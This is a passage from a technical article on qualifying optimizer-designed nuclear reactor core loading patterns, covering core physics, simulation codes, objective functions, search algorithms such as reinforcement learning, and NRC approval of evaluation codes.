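# Qualifying Optimizer-Designed Artifacts for Safety-Critical Use: Lessons from Nuclear Core Design Codes

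## How reactor cores are designed and who checks them

Nuclear core design is the engineering work of choosing which fuel goes into a reactor and where each piece sits. Most operators repeat this work every year or two, and for decades they have used computers to search for good arrangements. Someone must then show that the chosen arrangement is safe, mostly by calculation, because the core has not yet run. Qualification is the evidence and review on which an operator or regulator bases acceptance of a code or design for a stated safety use. The nuclear industry's approach matters to other fields now that AI systems propose designs that people evaluate with computer models before anyone builds them.

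### Fuel, cycles and reloads

A pressurized water reactor (PWR), the most common kind of power reactor, runs on ceramic pellets of uranium dioxide less than a centimetre across. Manufacturers stack the pellets in sealed zirconium-alloy tubes to make fuel rods, then fix the rods in a square frame to form a fuel assembly, which goes into and comes out of the reactor as a single unit. Braidwood 1 in Illinois has 193 assemblies with 264 rods in each, according to the University of Chicago's *braidwood No1 configuration*. That makes about 51,000 rods, holding 101 tonnes of heavy metal in a core 3.65 metres high. Pressurized water flows up between the rods, carrying off heat and slowing the neutrons so that they are more likely to split uranium.

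Each fission releases heat and a few neutrons, some of which cause further fissions. Engineers write *k* for the ratio of the number of neutrons in one generation to the number in the previous one. Power holds steady when *k* = 1. Reactivity, defined as (*k* − 1)/*k*, measures the distance from that balance. A freshly loaded core has a large surplus of reactivity, which is cancelled by neutron absorbers: boron dissolved in the water, movable control rods, and "burnable poisons" built into some of the fuel. The surplus shrinks as the uranium burns. The operating cycle ends when the surplus is gone and the reactor can no longer hold full power.

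Refuelling a PWR means shutting it down and opening the vessel. Operators usually do this every 12 to 24 months and replace a third, a quarter or a fifth of the assemblies each time, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s *Reload Design and Core Management in Operating Nuclear Power Plants* (2020). Salem, South Texas and Vogtle, American plants with 193-assembly cores, refuel every 18 to 24 months and replace roughly a third, according to the course handout *Pressurized Water Reactor*. That means about 64 fresh assemblies go in and about 129 used ones stay, usually in new positions. This exchange is called a reload, and the assignment of fresh and used assemblies to positions for one cycle is called the loading pattern.

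Each reload needs its own design because plants don't run exactly as planned. An outage is delayed, the grid needs power for another month, or a leaking assembly has to come out early, and the used fuel then has a different history from the one in the plan. In principle, an operator could reuse the last pattern if every reload had the same number of fresh assemblies, the same enrichment (the share of fissile uranium-235) and the same arrangement. The core would then settle into an "equilibrium cycle" that repeats itself, but according to the IAEA document, real plants never quite reach one.

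Longer cycles make core design harder. The same document gives the example of a Soviet-designed VVER-440. On annual cycles, with a third of the core replaced each time, the reactor needed fuel enriched to 3.2 percent and got about 30 gigawatt-days of heat from each tonne of uranium. After a 10 percent power increase and a move to 18-month cycles, the figures rise to 4.7 percent and more than 50 gigawatt-days. The core then starts each cycle with more surplus reactivity to control, and its old fuel is more heavily irradiated.

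The arrangement of fuel assemblies affects fuel costs because, with the same set of assemblies, a pattern that leaks fewer neutrons out of the core's edge runs longer. *Plant Reload Optimization Framework Overview & Demonstration* (Kim, Abdo and colleagues, 2024) puts the fuel bill of a typical reactor at about $43 million a year and counts 7 × 10³² possible arrangements in a 157-assembly example. According to the IAEA document, the most economical loading generally lies close to the safety limits. This closeness causes most of the difficulty in checking these designs.

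### The safety quantities

Power is never even across a core. At Braidwood the average is 104.5 kilowatts per litre and the peak 232, a ratio of about 2.2. Ratios of this sort are peaking factors, and designers watch two:

- *F*<sub>Q</sub> is the highest local power anywhere in the core divided by the core average.
- *F*<sub>ΔH</sub> is the power of the hottest rod, taken over its whole length, divided by the power of the average rod.

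A limit on local power alone would not be enough, as *Heat Flux Hot Channel Factor*, a page on an educational site, explains. A rod could run just under the local limit at every height, and the water rising past it would then gather too much heat to cool the upper part of the rod properly.

Peaking matters because a rod that gives off too much heat can lose its cooling. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, explains the physics in its *General Electric Systems Technology Manual* (2011). Small bubbles form on the metal and are swept away, which stirs the water and moves heat so well that the surface stays only slightly hotter than the coolant. At higher heat flow, steam begins to blanket the metal. Steam insulates, so the surface temperature first swings and then climbs steeply, and the tube may crack and release radioactive material. In a PWR, the onset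 of this steam blanketing is called "departure from nucleate boiling" (DNB). The safety measure is the DNB ratio, which is the heat flux at which DNB would occur divided by the actual heat flux. A boiling water reactor has a similar measure, the critical power ratio, which is the power at which a bundle would lose effective cooling divided by its actual power. Under NRC guidance, the limit on the DNB ratio should give a 95 percent probability, at 95 percent confidence, that the hottest rod keeps its cooling in normal operation and expected upsets.

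Shutdown margin is the amount by which the control rods can push the core below *k* = 1. Engineers calculate it assuming that the most effective rod is stuck outside the core. The margin must also hold when the water is cold, because cooling a PWR usually adds reactivity. The loading pattern affects the margin because a control rod absorbs more neutrons where more of them pass.

Burnup is the heat that fuel has produced per tonne of uranium, and it serves as a measure of the fuel's age. As burnup rises, gas builds up inside the rod and its tube corrodes, so fuel makers and regulators set a maximum. The arrangement of fuel in the core can also protect old fuel. In its evaluation of a Westinghouse request for a higher burnup limit, the NRC observed that placing the most heavily burned assemblies only at the edge of the core limits their power.

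The boron concentration falls through the cycle along with the surplus reactivity. Water expands as it heats up and carries some of the dissolved boron out of the core, which removes absorber. If the concentration is too high at the start of the cycle, warmer water can raise the reactivity instead of lowering it. Designers therefore cap the peak concentration, at 1,300 parts per million in the example by Kim and colleagues.

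Analysts usually do the accident analysis with deliberately pessimistic values for quantities like these and then show that each new core stays within them, so they seldom rerun every accident calculation for every reload. The IAEA document calls the assumed values reload design limits. Checking a reload mostly means calculating a few dozen numbers and comparing them with these limits.

### The two-step calculation

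An exact calculation would follow neutrons of every energy and direction through all 51,000 rods, repeatedly as the fuel changes. Monte Carlo codes, which simulate individual neutrons by random sampling, come closest to this, but they take too much computing time for routine work over whole cycles. The standard method therefore splits the calculation into parts. *Multi-Cycle PWR Modeling with DRAGON and PARCS* (Meunier, 2025) explains this method clearly and applies it to seven cycles of three reactors.

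The first step models a single assembly. A lattice code (DRAGON, in this case) takes a two-dimensional slice with every rod in place and calculates the neutron flux φ, a measure of how many neutrons pass each point, from data in 295 energy groups. It then replaces the detailed assembly with a uniform block that has the same overall reaction rates. The properties it averages are cross sections, written Σ, which express how likely a neutron is to be absorbed, to scatter or to cause fission per unit of distance travelled. The average weights each point and energy by the flux there:

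$$\bar{\Sigma} = \frac{\int\!\!\int \Sigma\,\phi\; dE\,dV}{\int\!\!\int \phi\; dE\,dV}$$

Only two energy groups remain, fast and slow. The code repeats this calculation for many burnups, temperatures, water densities and boron concentrations, and stores the results in a table.

The second step models the whole core. A core simulator (PARCS) treats it as a stack of such blocks, each about 20 centimetres wide, and looks up their properties in the table. In each block and each energy group *g* it balances the neutrons lost against the neutrons gained:

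$$-D_g\nabla^2\phi_g + \Sigma_{r,g}\phi_g = \sum_{g'\neq g}\Sigma_{s,g'\to g}\,\phi_{g'} + \frac{\chi_g}{k}\sum_{g'}\nu\Sigma_{f,g'}\,\phi_{g'}$$

The left side of the equation represents neutrons that drift out of the block (*D* is the diffusion coefficient) and neutrons that leave the group by absorption or a change of energy. The right side represents neutrons that scatter in from the other group and neutrons born in fission, a fraction χ of which start in group *g*. The simulator solves for the flux, adjusts the boron until *k* = 1, calculates the power, advances the fuel burnup by a few days or weeks, and repeats. It outputs the peaking factors, the boron curve and the burnup of every assembly.

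Both steps are approximations. The equation assumes that neutrons diffuse like heat through metal, which is a poor description near control rods and at the edge of the core. The lattice code calculates each assembly as if it were surrounded by endless copies of itself, but in the real core a fresh assembly may stand next to one that has burned for three years. Simulators correct for this, but the remaining error still depends on which assemblies are neighbours, and so on the loading pattern.

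The results also depend on the person running the code. Meunier shows boron curves for the first three cycles of Turkey Point 3 in Florida, calculated with and without a record of the conditions under which the fuel had burned. Accounting for Pyrex absorber rods in the table changed the prediction most, especially in the first cycle. The history of the water density had the next largest effect, and the history of the fuel temperature had almost none. The same simulator gave different answers because somebody had prepared the table differently, not because of a programming error.

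Many countries use this scheme, with different lattice codes and simulators. The Belgian engineering firm Tractebel, for instance, uses the lattice code LWRWIMS and the simulator PANTHER, as *Optimized design of reactor cores for continuous operation* describes.

### Why acceptance rests on calculation

A loading pattern exists only on paper until the refuelling outage, and by then the utility has already bought the fuel. The peak power ten months into the cycle depends on how the core burned for the first nine, so it can't be measured at startup. Other quantities could be measured only in accidents that nobody will stage in a working power plant. To find the boiling limits, General Electric built full-size bundles with electrically heated rods at a test facility in San Jose and raised the power until the cooling began to fail. The formula derived from these tests must also hold for nuclear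 fuel.

Once the core is loaded, operators measure the boron concentration at which the chain reaction first sustains itself, how strongly the control rods suppress the reaction, and how symmetrically power is distributed across the core. These measurements are good tests of the simulator. But the detectors respond to neutrons and sit in a limited number of places, so finding the power of the hottest rod from their readings requires further calculation.

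### Search tool, evaluator and design

Kim and colleagues' framework, built at Idaho National Laboratory, separates the search tool, the evaluator and the design, which are easily confused. The search tool is a genetic algorithm, which proposes candidates, keeps the best and recombines them. The evaluator, either PARCS or the commercial simulator SIMULATE, predicts how each candidate will behave, and that prediction is used to score it. The resulting design is a loading pattern. In one demonstration, the search ran 200 candidates through 90 rounds, requiring up to 18,000 core calculations, so a fast, approximate evaluator is useful. *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025) points out that in practice engineers also apply their own judgment and rules of thumb.

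A poor search tool costs money by finding a pattern that runs for 364 days when a better one would have run for 383, but a poor evaluator can pass an unsafe core. The draft section on nuclear design in the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (1996) reflects this difference. It directs reviewers to power distributions, reactivity, control rods, the analytical methods and the data behind them, and none of its areas of review concerns how the designer found the pattern.

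Search can make errors in the evaluator more serious. The three optimized patterns that Kim and colleagues show from a second demonstration all lie within 1 percent of the limits on *F*<sub>Q</sub>, *F*<sub>ΔH</sub> and boron, so a small error in the evaluator could mean that any of them actually exceeds a limit. Whether that matters depends on the safety margin, which is the distance left between the predicted value and the limit after an allowance for uncertainty. Search also favours candidates whose performance the evaluator overestimates, an effect known as selection bias.

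### Verification, validation and qualification

The IAEA's safety glossary defines verification of a model as determining whether the computer model correctly implements the intended mathematics, and validation as determining whether the model adequately represents the real system, by comparing predictions with observations. A simulator might solve the diffusion equation to ten digits and pass every verification test, yet still be wrong beside a control rod, where the equation is inaccurate. Only a comparison with measurements, or with a better model that has itself been checked against measurements, would reveal the error. Usage varies, and the NRC's 1996 draft uses the phrase "verification of the analytical methods by comparison with measured data" for what the IAEA calls validation.

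The IAEA's guide on safety analysis recommends validating codes against four kinds of evidence: simple problems with known solutions, experiments on one phenomenon at a time, experiments that combine most of the relevant physics (often at reduced scale), and data from real plants. It also recommends that the developer and the user each assess the code. Agreement with experimental data can be misleading if analysts have tuned the code to it, so the IAEA's *Core Management and Fuel Handling for Nuclear Power Plants* (2022) advises them to run validation tests, where possible, without knowing the experimental results.

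Validation holds only for the designs and conditions behind the evidence, called the validated range, and a new fuel or absorber can fall outside it. A note in the glossary's entry on validation applies the same limit to underground waste disposal, where the scales of time and space rule out testing the whole system: "models cannot be 'validated' for that which cannot be observed".

Qualification covers more than verification or validation. It includes the size of the code's errors, the input data, the training of the people who run the code, and the judgment of reviewers. Even a well-validated simulator gives a worthless result if someone enters the wrong fuel enrichment.

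### Who does the checking

The vendor designs and makes the fuel, and often owns the codes. The utility operates the plant and is responsible for its safety, no matter who did the calculations. Some utilities buy each reload design from the vendor, and others do the work themselves. The Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation, which runs a reactor in Kansas, committed in 1988 to building its own reload design group. It licensed methods from Babcock & Wilcox Fuel and from Westinghouse, and described its process in topical reports, which the NRC reviews once so that later applications can cite the approval. It also asked the NRC to approve the matching changes to its operating rules.

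The NRC reviews the methods and the resulting limits, and may check them with its own calculations. Its 1996 draft says that methods should represent the state of the art and that the validating experiments should be adequate and "encompass a sufficient range". It sets no specific criteria for a core design code, which leaves much to the reviewer's judgment.

Requirements for core design codes vary by country. According to the IAEA, Finland requires verification and validation but lets the code's author decide how to do them, Germany may require the code to run a specified set of benchmarks, and Russia and the United States may require official certification. The IAEA's standards do not bind its member states, though many include them in their national rules.

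The work of qualifying a core runs in roughly this order, though some steps come once for a code and others return with every reload:

1. The utility and the designer state what the core must deliver and which limits it must respect, and a search tool looks for patterns that fit.
2. The regulator approves the analysis code, and its owner keeps the approval current as the code changes.
3. Analysts test the code on benchmark problems.
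4. They set margins large enough to cover the code's errors, including whatever the search has added.
5. They check that the new design lies within the validated range.
6. Other people recalculate the design, ideally with different tools and methods.
7. The operator measures the core at startup and watches it until the next refuelling.

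## Stating the requirements and searching for a design

A reload design starts from a list of separate limits, but a search tool ranks patterns by a single number. Designers therefore combine the limits into one score, called the objective function, and the tool looks for the pattern that scores best. A requirement left out of both the score and the rules for proposing patterns has no influence on the result.

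### From limits to a score

Seurin and Shirvan (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Nuclear Power Plant Fuel Optimization*, built a score for a Westinghouse-type PWR with 193 assemblies, 89 of them fresh at each reload. It combines the fuel cost of electricity with a penalty for each broken limit. The search maximizes the score, so costs and penalties carry a minus sign:

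$$f(x) = -\mathrm{LCOE}(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{7}\gamma_i\,\Phi_i(x) + b(x)$$

$$\Phi_i(x)=\begin{cases}\left(\dfrac{x_i-c_i}{c_i}\right)^2 & \text{if the pattern breaks limit } i\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *x* is a loading pattern. LCOE is the levelized cost of electricity in dollars per megawatt-hour, which in this work counts only the fuel. The core simulator SIMULATE3 predicts the value *x<sub>i</sub>* of each quantity that has a limit, and *c<sub>i</sub>* is the limit. The bonus *b* is 1 if the pattern meets every limit and 0 if it doesn't. The weight γ<sub>i</sub> is 25,000 for the first five limits in this table and 1,000 for the last two.

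| Quantity | Limit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle length | at least 500 days at full power | keeps to the refuelling schedule |
| Rod peaking factor, *F*<sub>ΔH</sub> | at most 1.45 | preserves the margin to steam blanketing |
| Local peaking factor, *F*<sub>Q</sub> | at most 1.85 | limits temperature at the pellet's centre and stress between pellet and tube |
| Boron concentration | at most 1,200 ppm | keeps warmer water from raising reactivity; limits boron deposits on the fuel |
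| Peak burnup | at most 62 GWd per tonne | limits ageing of the fuel, such as hydrogen build-up |
| Different enrichments in the fresh fuel | 2 or 3 | suits the fuel vendor; helps flatten the power |
| Different burnable-poison designs | 1 to 3 | same |

Seurin and Shirvan handle other requirements by preventing the tool from proposing patterns that break them. Twice-burned fuel goes at the edge of the core, where fresh fuel is not allowed. Fresh assemblies may not form a square, because that raises the risk of fuel failure if reactivity suddenly jumps. These rules and a few others cut the number of possible patterns from about 10⁵² to 10²⁹.

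### Two patterns scored by hand

Seurin and Shirvan (2024), in *Surpassing legacy approaches to PWR core reload optimization with single-objective Reinforcement learning*, kept the formula but asked for a cycle of exactly 500 days, to fit an 18-month schedule. They list the best pattern that each of five search tools found. Two of them make a useful exercise:

| | Limit | Feasible pattern | Slightly infeasible pattern |
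|---|---|---|---|
| *F*<sub>Q</sub> | 1.85 | 1.815 | 1.821 |
| *F*<sub>ΔH</sub> | 1.45 | 1.436 | **1.455** |
| Boron (ppm) | 1,200 | 1,178 | 1,194.5 |
| Peak burnup (GWd/t) | 62 | 61.415 | 61.029 |
| Cycle length (days) | 500 | 500 | **500.6** |
| Fuel cost ($/MWh) | none | 5.605 | 5.588 |
| Published score | | −4.605 | −5.920 |

The feasible pattern pays no penalty and earns the bonus, so its score is −5.605 + 1 = −4.605. The other pattern exceeds the rod peaking limit by 0.005 and runs 0.6 days too long. It loses the bonus and pays two penalties:

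$$-5.588 - 25{,}000\left(\frac{0.005}{1.45}\right)^2 - 25{,}000\left(\frac{0.6}{500}\right)^2 = -5.588 - 0.297 - 0.036 = -5.921$$

The difference from the published figure is due to rounding. Under the original rule of *at least* 500 days, the last penalty disappears and the score is −5.885.

The formula above corrects a misprint in both papers. As printed, the penalty applies when *x<sub>i</sub>* ≤ *c<sub>i</sub>*, which for peaking, boron and burnup is when the pattern respects the limit. The feasible pattern would then score about −26.5. Applying the penalty to broken limits instead reproduces all five published scores to within rounding, and according to the 2023 text, the penalty disappears once a pattern satisfies the constraints. So the programs evidently used the right version. If the error had been in the code, the search would have favoured cores that break the limits, even with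 every simulator prediction correct. Checking the final pattern against the original list would have revealed the error.

Even a correct formula loses some information. Because violations are squared, small ones carry very small penalties. Exceeding a limit by 1 percent carries a penalty of 2.5 points, equivalent to $2.50 per megawatt-hour, but exceeding it by 0.1 percent carries a penalty of only 0.025 points. The infeasible pattern's fuel is 1.7 cents per megawatt-hour cheaper than the feasible one's, and without the one-point bonus, that saving would offset the penalty for exceeding a limit by 0.08 percent.

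Once a design is within the limits, extra margin does not improve its score. A rod peaking factor of 1.449 counts the same as one of 1.30, although the lower value leaves far more allowance for error in the simulator. Exceeding a limit by 1 percent also adds the same penalty for burnup as for peaking, whatever the consequences in the reactor. Seurin and Shirvan chose the weight by trying values between 1,000 and 100,000 and keeping the one that made the search work best, and they describe the shape of the objective as a "fudge factor". That is a reasonable way to steer a search, but the resulting weights do not indicate which violation is more dangerous.

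The score also assumes an equilibrium cycle, but in a real plant the previous cycle may have ended early or late. *Nuclear Physics Methodology for Reload Design* (Flores, Jefferies and colleagues, 1984) describes how designers at Duke Power, a utility in the Carolinas, allowed for this. They recalculated how reactivity responds to warmer water if the previous cycle ended early, and the power peaks if it ended late.

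### Three ways of searching

Simulated annealing, genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning all call the simulator thousands of times. They differ in how they choose the next pattern to try.

Simulated annealing takes its name from the slow cooling of metal. The program makes a small random change to the current pattern, affecting about three entries in Seurin and Shirvan's version, and scores the result. It always accepts an improvement. It accepts a worse pattern with probability

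$$P = e^{-d/T}$$

where *d* is the loss in score and *T* is a "temperature" that the program lowers as the search proceeds. Moving from the feasible pattern above to the infeasible one loses 1.315 points. At *T* = 1 the program would accept that move 27 percent of the time, and at *T* = 0.1 about twice in a million. Early on, the search can therefore leave a poor region by passing through worse patterns, and later it settles into the best region it has reached. Seurin and Shirvan ran 32 of these searches side by side and periodically restarted them, favouring the better patterns as starting points.

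A genetic algorithm works on a population of patterns. In Seurin and Shirvan's variant, called an evolution strategy, the program scores 32 patterns per round, keeps the best two and builds the next 32 from them. It produces some by crossover, in which two patterns exchange a stretch of core positions, others by mutation, which changes positions at random, and a few by copying. Each pattern has its own mutation rates, so rates that produce good patterns are kept along with them. If crossover places the same used assembly twice, the program replaces the duplicate with a random one that is still available.

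Reinforcement learning replaces these fixed rules with a neural network that the program trains during the search. Seurin and Shirvan use a method called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The network, known as the policy, gives a probability to each choice of assembly at each position, and the program repeats four steps:

1. It draws a batch of complete patterns at random according to those probabilities. With 32 parallel processes drawing four each, a batch is 128 patterns.
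2. It runs the simulator on each pattern and works out the score.
3. It subtracts the score that a second function, trained alongside the policy, predicted. The difference is the advantage, *A*.
4. It adjusts the network so that the choices behind better-than-expected patterns become more probable and the others less so.

The fourth step needs a brake, or one lucky batch could overturn everything the network has learned. PPO maximizes

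$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\bigl(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr)\right]$$

where *r* is the new probability of a choice divided by its old probability. If a choice turned out well, raising *r* above 1 + ε brings no further gain. If it turned out badly, lowering *r* below 1 − ε brings none either. A separate term rewards randomness, which keeps the network from settling too early.

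In the 2023 work, one run took 24 hours and 40,000 to 50,000 simulator calls. Speed matters commercially because a utility may have only one to three days for an emergency redesign, and Seurin and Shirvan estimate that an idle plant loses about a million dollars a day.

### How the tools compare

Seurin and Shirvan tested PPO against annealing, the evolution strategy, tabu search and PESA. Tabu search tries many small changes, takes the best and temporarily forbids a return to recent moves. PESA combines an evolution strategy, annealing and a third method, which share a pool of patterns. The five test problems had 89, 85 or 81 fresh assemblies and used one-eighth or one-quarter symmetry, meaning that the program designs that fraction of the core and copies it to the rest. Using fewer fresh assemblies saves money but makes the limits harder to meet.

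Each tool ran ten times on each problem, with up to 20,000 simulator calls per run. The table shows the average of the best scores from those runs. A score above −5 means the pattern meets every limit.

| Problem | Possible patterns | PPO | Evolution strategy | PESA | Tabu search | Annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 fresh, eighth | 10²⁹ | **−8.1** | −28.0 | −36.6 | −67.3 | −70.2 |
| 81 fresh, eighth | 10²⁸ | **−8.6** | −17.0 | −44.0 | −90.6 | −95.9 |
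| 89 fresh, quarter | 10³⁴ | **−5.6** | −56.0 | −18.4 | −87.4 | −139.2 |
| 85 fresh, quarter | 10³⁸ | **−15.2** | −20.6 | −21.0 | −69.6 | −113.2 |
| 81 fresh, quarter | 10³¹ | −32.0 | **−15.2** | −43.6 | −90.7 | −139.6 |

PPO came first on four problems and the evolution strategy on the fifth, but no tool's average reached the feasible range. In longer runs of 50,000 calls, PPO found a feasible pattern on three problems and the evolution strategy on one. On the problem with 85 fresh assemblies, PPO's best pattern failed only because its cycle lasted 500.8 days instead of exactly 500.

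The paper's abstract overstates the results when it describes PPO as statistically superior to the other tools. Seurin and Shirvan count a difference as significant if the *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the tools were equally good, is below 0.1. By that standard, PPO's best patterns beat annealing's on four of the five problems but beat the evolution strategy's on only one, with a *p*-value of 0.08. On the other four problems, the *p*-values for the comparison with the evolution strategy range from 0.21 to 0.90.

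Tuning could also explain part of the gap. In a short trial of five annealing settings, the best score ranged from −10 to −300 depending on the setting. PPO's settings came from the entire 2023 study, which used the first of these test problems. Seurin and Shirvan also cite a 2023 conference paper by Delipei and colleagues in which PPO performed better than a genetic algorithm but worse than an annealing program that earlier research had tuned. PPO is clearly competitive, but the evidence for a general ranking is weak.

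### What utilities use

Many core designers still arrange the fuel by hand, which Seurin and Shirvan describe as the prevalent method in the industry. In the 2024 paper they report that Duke Energy sometimes uses a program called FORMOSA-P and Southern Nuclear sometimes uses one called ROSA, both based on simulated annealing. Constellation, the utility that sponsored the comparison, preferred hand design. In his 2024 doctoral thesis, *Light Water Reactor Loading Pattern Optimization with Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Seurin concedes that the older search methods often fail to beat the expert designs that utilities prefer. He estimates the benefit of his own methods at more than $4 million per plant per year, but this is relative to off-the-shelf AI software rather than an expert's pattern, and he calls the benefits theoretical.

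FORMOSA-P could examine tens of thousands of patterns in several hours on a workstation of its day, according to *Optimization of reload core designs for pressurized water reactors* (1995). It gave the engineer a ranked set of candidates to choose from. Duke Power and another Carolina utility, CP&L, first had to connect FORMOSA to their own design codes, as *Integration of the FORMOSA PWR in-core fuel management optimization code* describes.

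ROSA comes from the Dutch company NRG PALLAS, whose *Fuel Management* lists 18 American reactors among its clients. ROSA calculates more than 70 quantities, including shutdown margin. *ROSA-BWR* (Gamarino and Wakker, 2025) presents a version for boiling water reactors.

The company's most detailed success story is from Ringhals 4 in Sweden, where the owner, Vattenfall, set up a blind contest between ROSA and its own design team over five consecutive cycles. Vattenfall wanted the fuel to deliver an extra 0.25 gigawatt-days per tonne before discharge. NRG PALLAS's *Reducing Operating costs for Vattenfall* reports a gain of 0.6, worth about €500,000 a cycle. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it usefully adds that Vattenfall's licensed code reproduced the burnup and safety margins that ROSA had predicted.

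### Why the best pattern lies close to a limit

Suppose that the cheapest acceptable pattern lay well inside every limit. If any small change would make it cheaper still, that change would also be acceptable, and the pattern wouldn't be the cheapest after all. The best design must therefore either touch a limit or sit at a point where no small change saves money. For a cost *C* and limits written as *g<sub>i</sub>* ≤ 0, the standard mathematical condition is

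$$\nabla C + \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla g_i = 0, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_i\, g_i = 0$$

The last part makes λ<sub>i</sub> zero for any limit the design doesn't reach. If it reaches none, the slope of the cost must be zero. Assemblies come in whole units, so a real pattern usually falls just short of the limit.

In a reactor core, the design usually reaches a limit before the slope reaches zero. Moving old fuel to the edge reduces neutron leakage and lengthens the cycle, but it also pushes power towards the middle. The designer can keep saving money this way until the core reaches a peaking limit.

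PPO's three feasible patterns from the long runs fit this account. Their rod peaking factors are 1.436, 1.432 and 1.450, against a limit of 1.45. Two of the patterns have peak burnups within 3 percent of the limit of 62, but the third reaches only 49.8. Optimization pushes a design toward the limits that restrict further savings, but not necessarily toward the others.

### Hazards outside the score

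A hazard that the score omits may shrink or grow during the search, depending on how it varies with the score. In a Purdue University doctoral thesis, *Optimization of Core Reload Design for Low-Leakage Fuel Management*, Kim looked for the loading pattern that gave the longest cycle at the Zion 1 reactor in Illinois within limits on power peaking. The best pattern lengthened the ninth cycle by almost 9 percent. It also cut the neutron dose to the reactor vessel by 30 percent, although the search did not aim at that, because keeping more neutrons in the core prolongs the cycle and lets fewer reach the vessel.

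Zion's operator was lucky in that respect. If a hazard grows as costs fall, the search will make it worse until some other limit stops it. One such hazard is the buildup of boron-bearing deposits on fuel run at high power, which distorted the power distribution at the Callaway plant in Missouri. The boron limit in Seurin and Shirvan's score guards against these deposits only indirectly.

Duke's 1984 criteria for a finished design include several that Seurin and Shirvan's score lacks. The core must have enough shutdown margin. The power peak must stay within limits if a control rod is ejected from the core or drops into it, and the jump in reactivity from an ejected rod must also stay within limits. Flores and colleagues had designers look first for a pattern with a flat power distribution and calculate these other quantities afterwards, and warned that the pattern might then need to change.

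*Computer-implemented method and system for designing a nuclear reactor core*, a patent application by Kropaczek, Andersen and colleagues (2007), describes the consequences of such changes in boiling water reactors. Designers convert the licensing limits they expect to matter into curves that a core simulator can check quickly. They ignore other limits until the licensing stage, assuming these will not restrict the design. According to the application, the ignored limits sometimes do restrict it, and the designer must then "detune" the core, for instance by adding fresh fuel. Experienced designers try to avoid this by adding informal "soft constraints" based on past trouble at the same plant.

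### Putting accident analysis into the search

Kropaczek and colleagues propose running the licensing codes during the search and adding their results to the score. This addresses the problem directly but could require a lot of computation, because an accident calculation has to follow both the core and the cooling system through a sequence of events, and a search may need tens of thousands of evaluations.

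Idaho National Laboratory has worked towards the same goal for pressurized water reactors. In *Demonstration of the Plant Fuel Reload Process Optimization for an Operating PWR*, Choi, Abdo and colleagues (2021) used a genetic algorithm to arrange the fuel in a generic reactor. They linked the core calculation to RELAP5-3D, a program that models coolant flow and plant accidents. In a separate part of the project, they used it to analyse ten kinds of accident, including a broken steam line, a seized coolant pump, a loss of coolant and an ejected control rod. They also tested an AI method for reducing the computing time, though the accuracy of machine-learned surrogates is a separate question. Two years later, the laboratory's *Pressurized-Water Reactor Core Design Demonstration with Genetic Algorithm* reported an optimized core design, with analyses of the plant's systems and the fuel.

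Kim, Abdo and colleagues (2024), in *A Full-scale Demonstration of Pressurized Water Reactor Core Design Optimization*, extended the search to successive fuel cycles, using a generic model of the AP1000, a newer Westinghouse design. They optimized the tenth cycle on its own and then the tenth and eleventh in sequence, and beat the reference design each time. They caution that optimizing one cycle at a time may miss the best plan over several years, because each core reuses fuel from the one before. A score that covers only one cycle does not account for the condition of the fuel left for the next.

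All this narrows the gap between what the search checks and what the licence requires, but it can't close it, because people still choose which accidents to include and how to model them.

### Who approves the search tool

American licensing documents regulate the methods used to evaluate a core but let the designer find the pattern in any way. One plant's technical specifications require that the analytical methods for setting core operating limits be "those previously reviewed and approved by the NRC", and then list the approved reports. The excerpt of the rule does not mention search tools.

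Duke's documents follow the same division. The NRC (1981) accepted the company's reload design method for its Oconee plant after a review of more than two years. In the 1984 report, Duke asked for approval of its methods at two more plants, McGuire and Catawba. The report names the codes, explains each calculation, and compares predictions with measured boron concentrations, control rod strengths and power distributions. It describes how the pattern is found with little more than the phrase "trial and error type search". In later slides for the NRC, Duke Energy again described its computer codes and analysis methods as approved and did not list a search tool among them.

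Whether a program needs approval depends on how a utility uses it, not on what the vendor calls it. ROSA contains its own core model, which needs no approval as long as its predictions only guide the search and an approved code recalculates the result. If a utility relied on those predictions to show that a core met its limits, ROSA would become part of the evaluation method and would need review.

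This division is sensible because a pattern's behaviour in the reactor doesn't depend on who or what proposed it, and checking one pattern is far easier than proving anything about a search among 10²⁹ possible patterns. Utilities can also replace annealing with PPO, or with manual design by an engineer, without asking the regulator to study the change.

But the division works only if the final checks cover every important hazard and the evaluator is accurate for the kind of pattern the search produces. Changing the search tool can weaken both conditions. Hand designers apply the soft constraints that Kropaczek and colleagues describe, but a program applies only those that someone has written down. A program may also score 50,000 candidates, far more than a person would try, which increases the risk of selection bias. Reviewers could address both problems by asking which limits the score included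 and how many candidates the tool tried, without having to approve the algorithm.

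## Getting an analysis code approved and keeping it approved

The NRC can let utilities choose their own search tool because an approved evaluator checks the result. The agency approves an "evaluation model", which the NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005) describes as one or more programs plus the assumptions, parameter values and input procedures that analysts need to apply them to a particular event. These other items also affect the results. Meunier's boron curves for Turkey Point 3, for example, shifted because the input table changed, while the simulator stayed the same.

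The NRC explains what it expects from a code most fully in its guidance for codes that analyse accidents. Its 1996 draft on nuclear design sets no specific criteria for core simulators.

### From an accident to an evaluation model

Regulatory Guide 1.203 describes good practice for people who develop evaluation models, and section 15.0.2 of the Standard Review Plan covers the same topics for NRC reviewers. Neither document is binding. The NRC announced both in a notice, *Regulatory Guide* (2006).

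Development has five stages, which a small-break loss-of-coolant accident illustrates well. In this accident, a pipe in the cooling system cracks, water drains out over minutes or hours, and emergency pumps have to keep the fuel cool.

The developer begins by specifying which accident and class of plant the model will cover and choosing the figures of merit, the calculated numbers on which the safety judgment will depend. For a loss-of-coolant accident, the main one is the highest temperature the metal fuel tubes reach, which American rules limit to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

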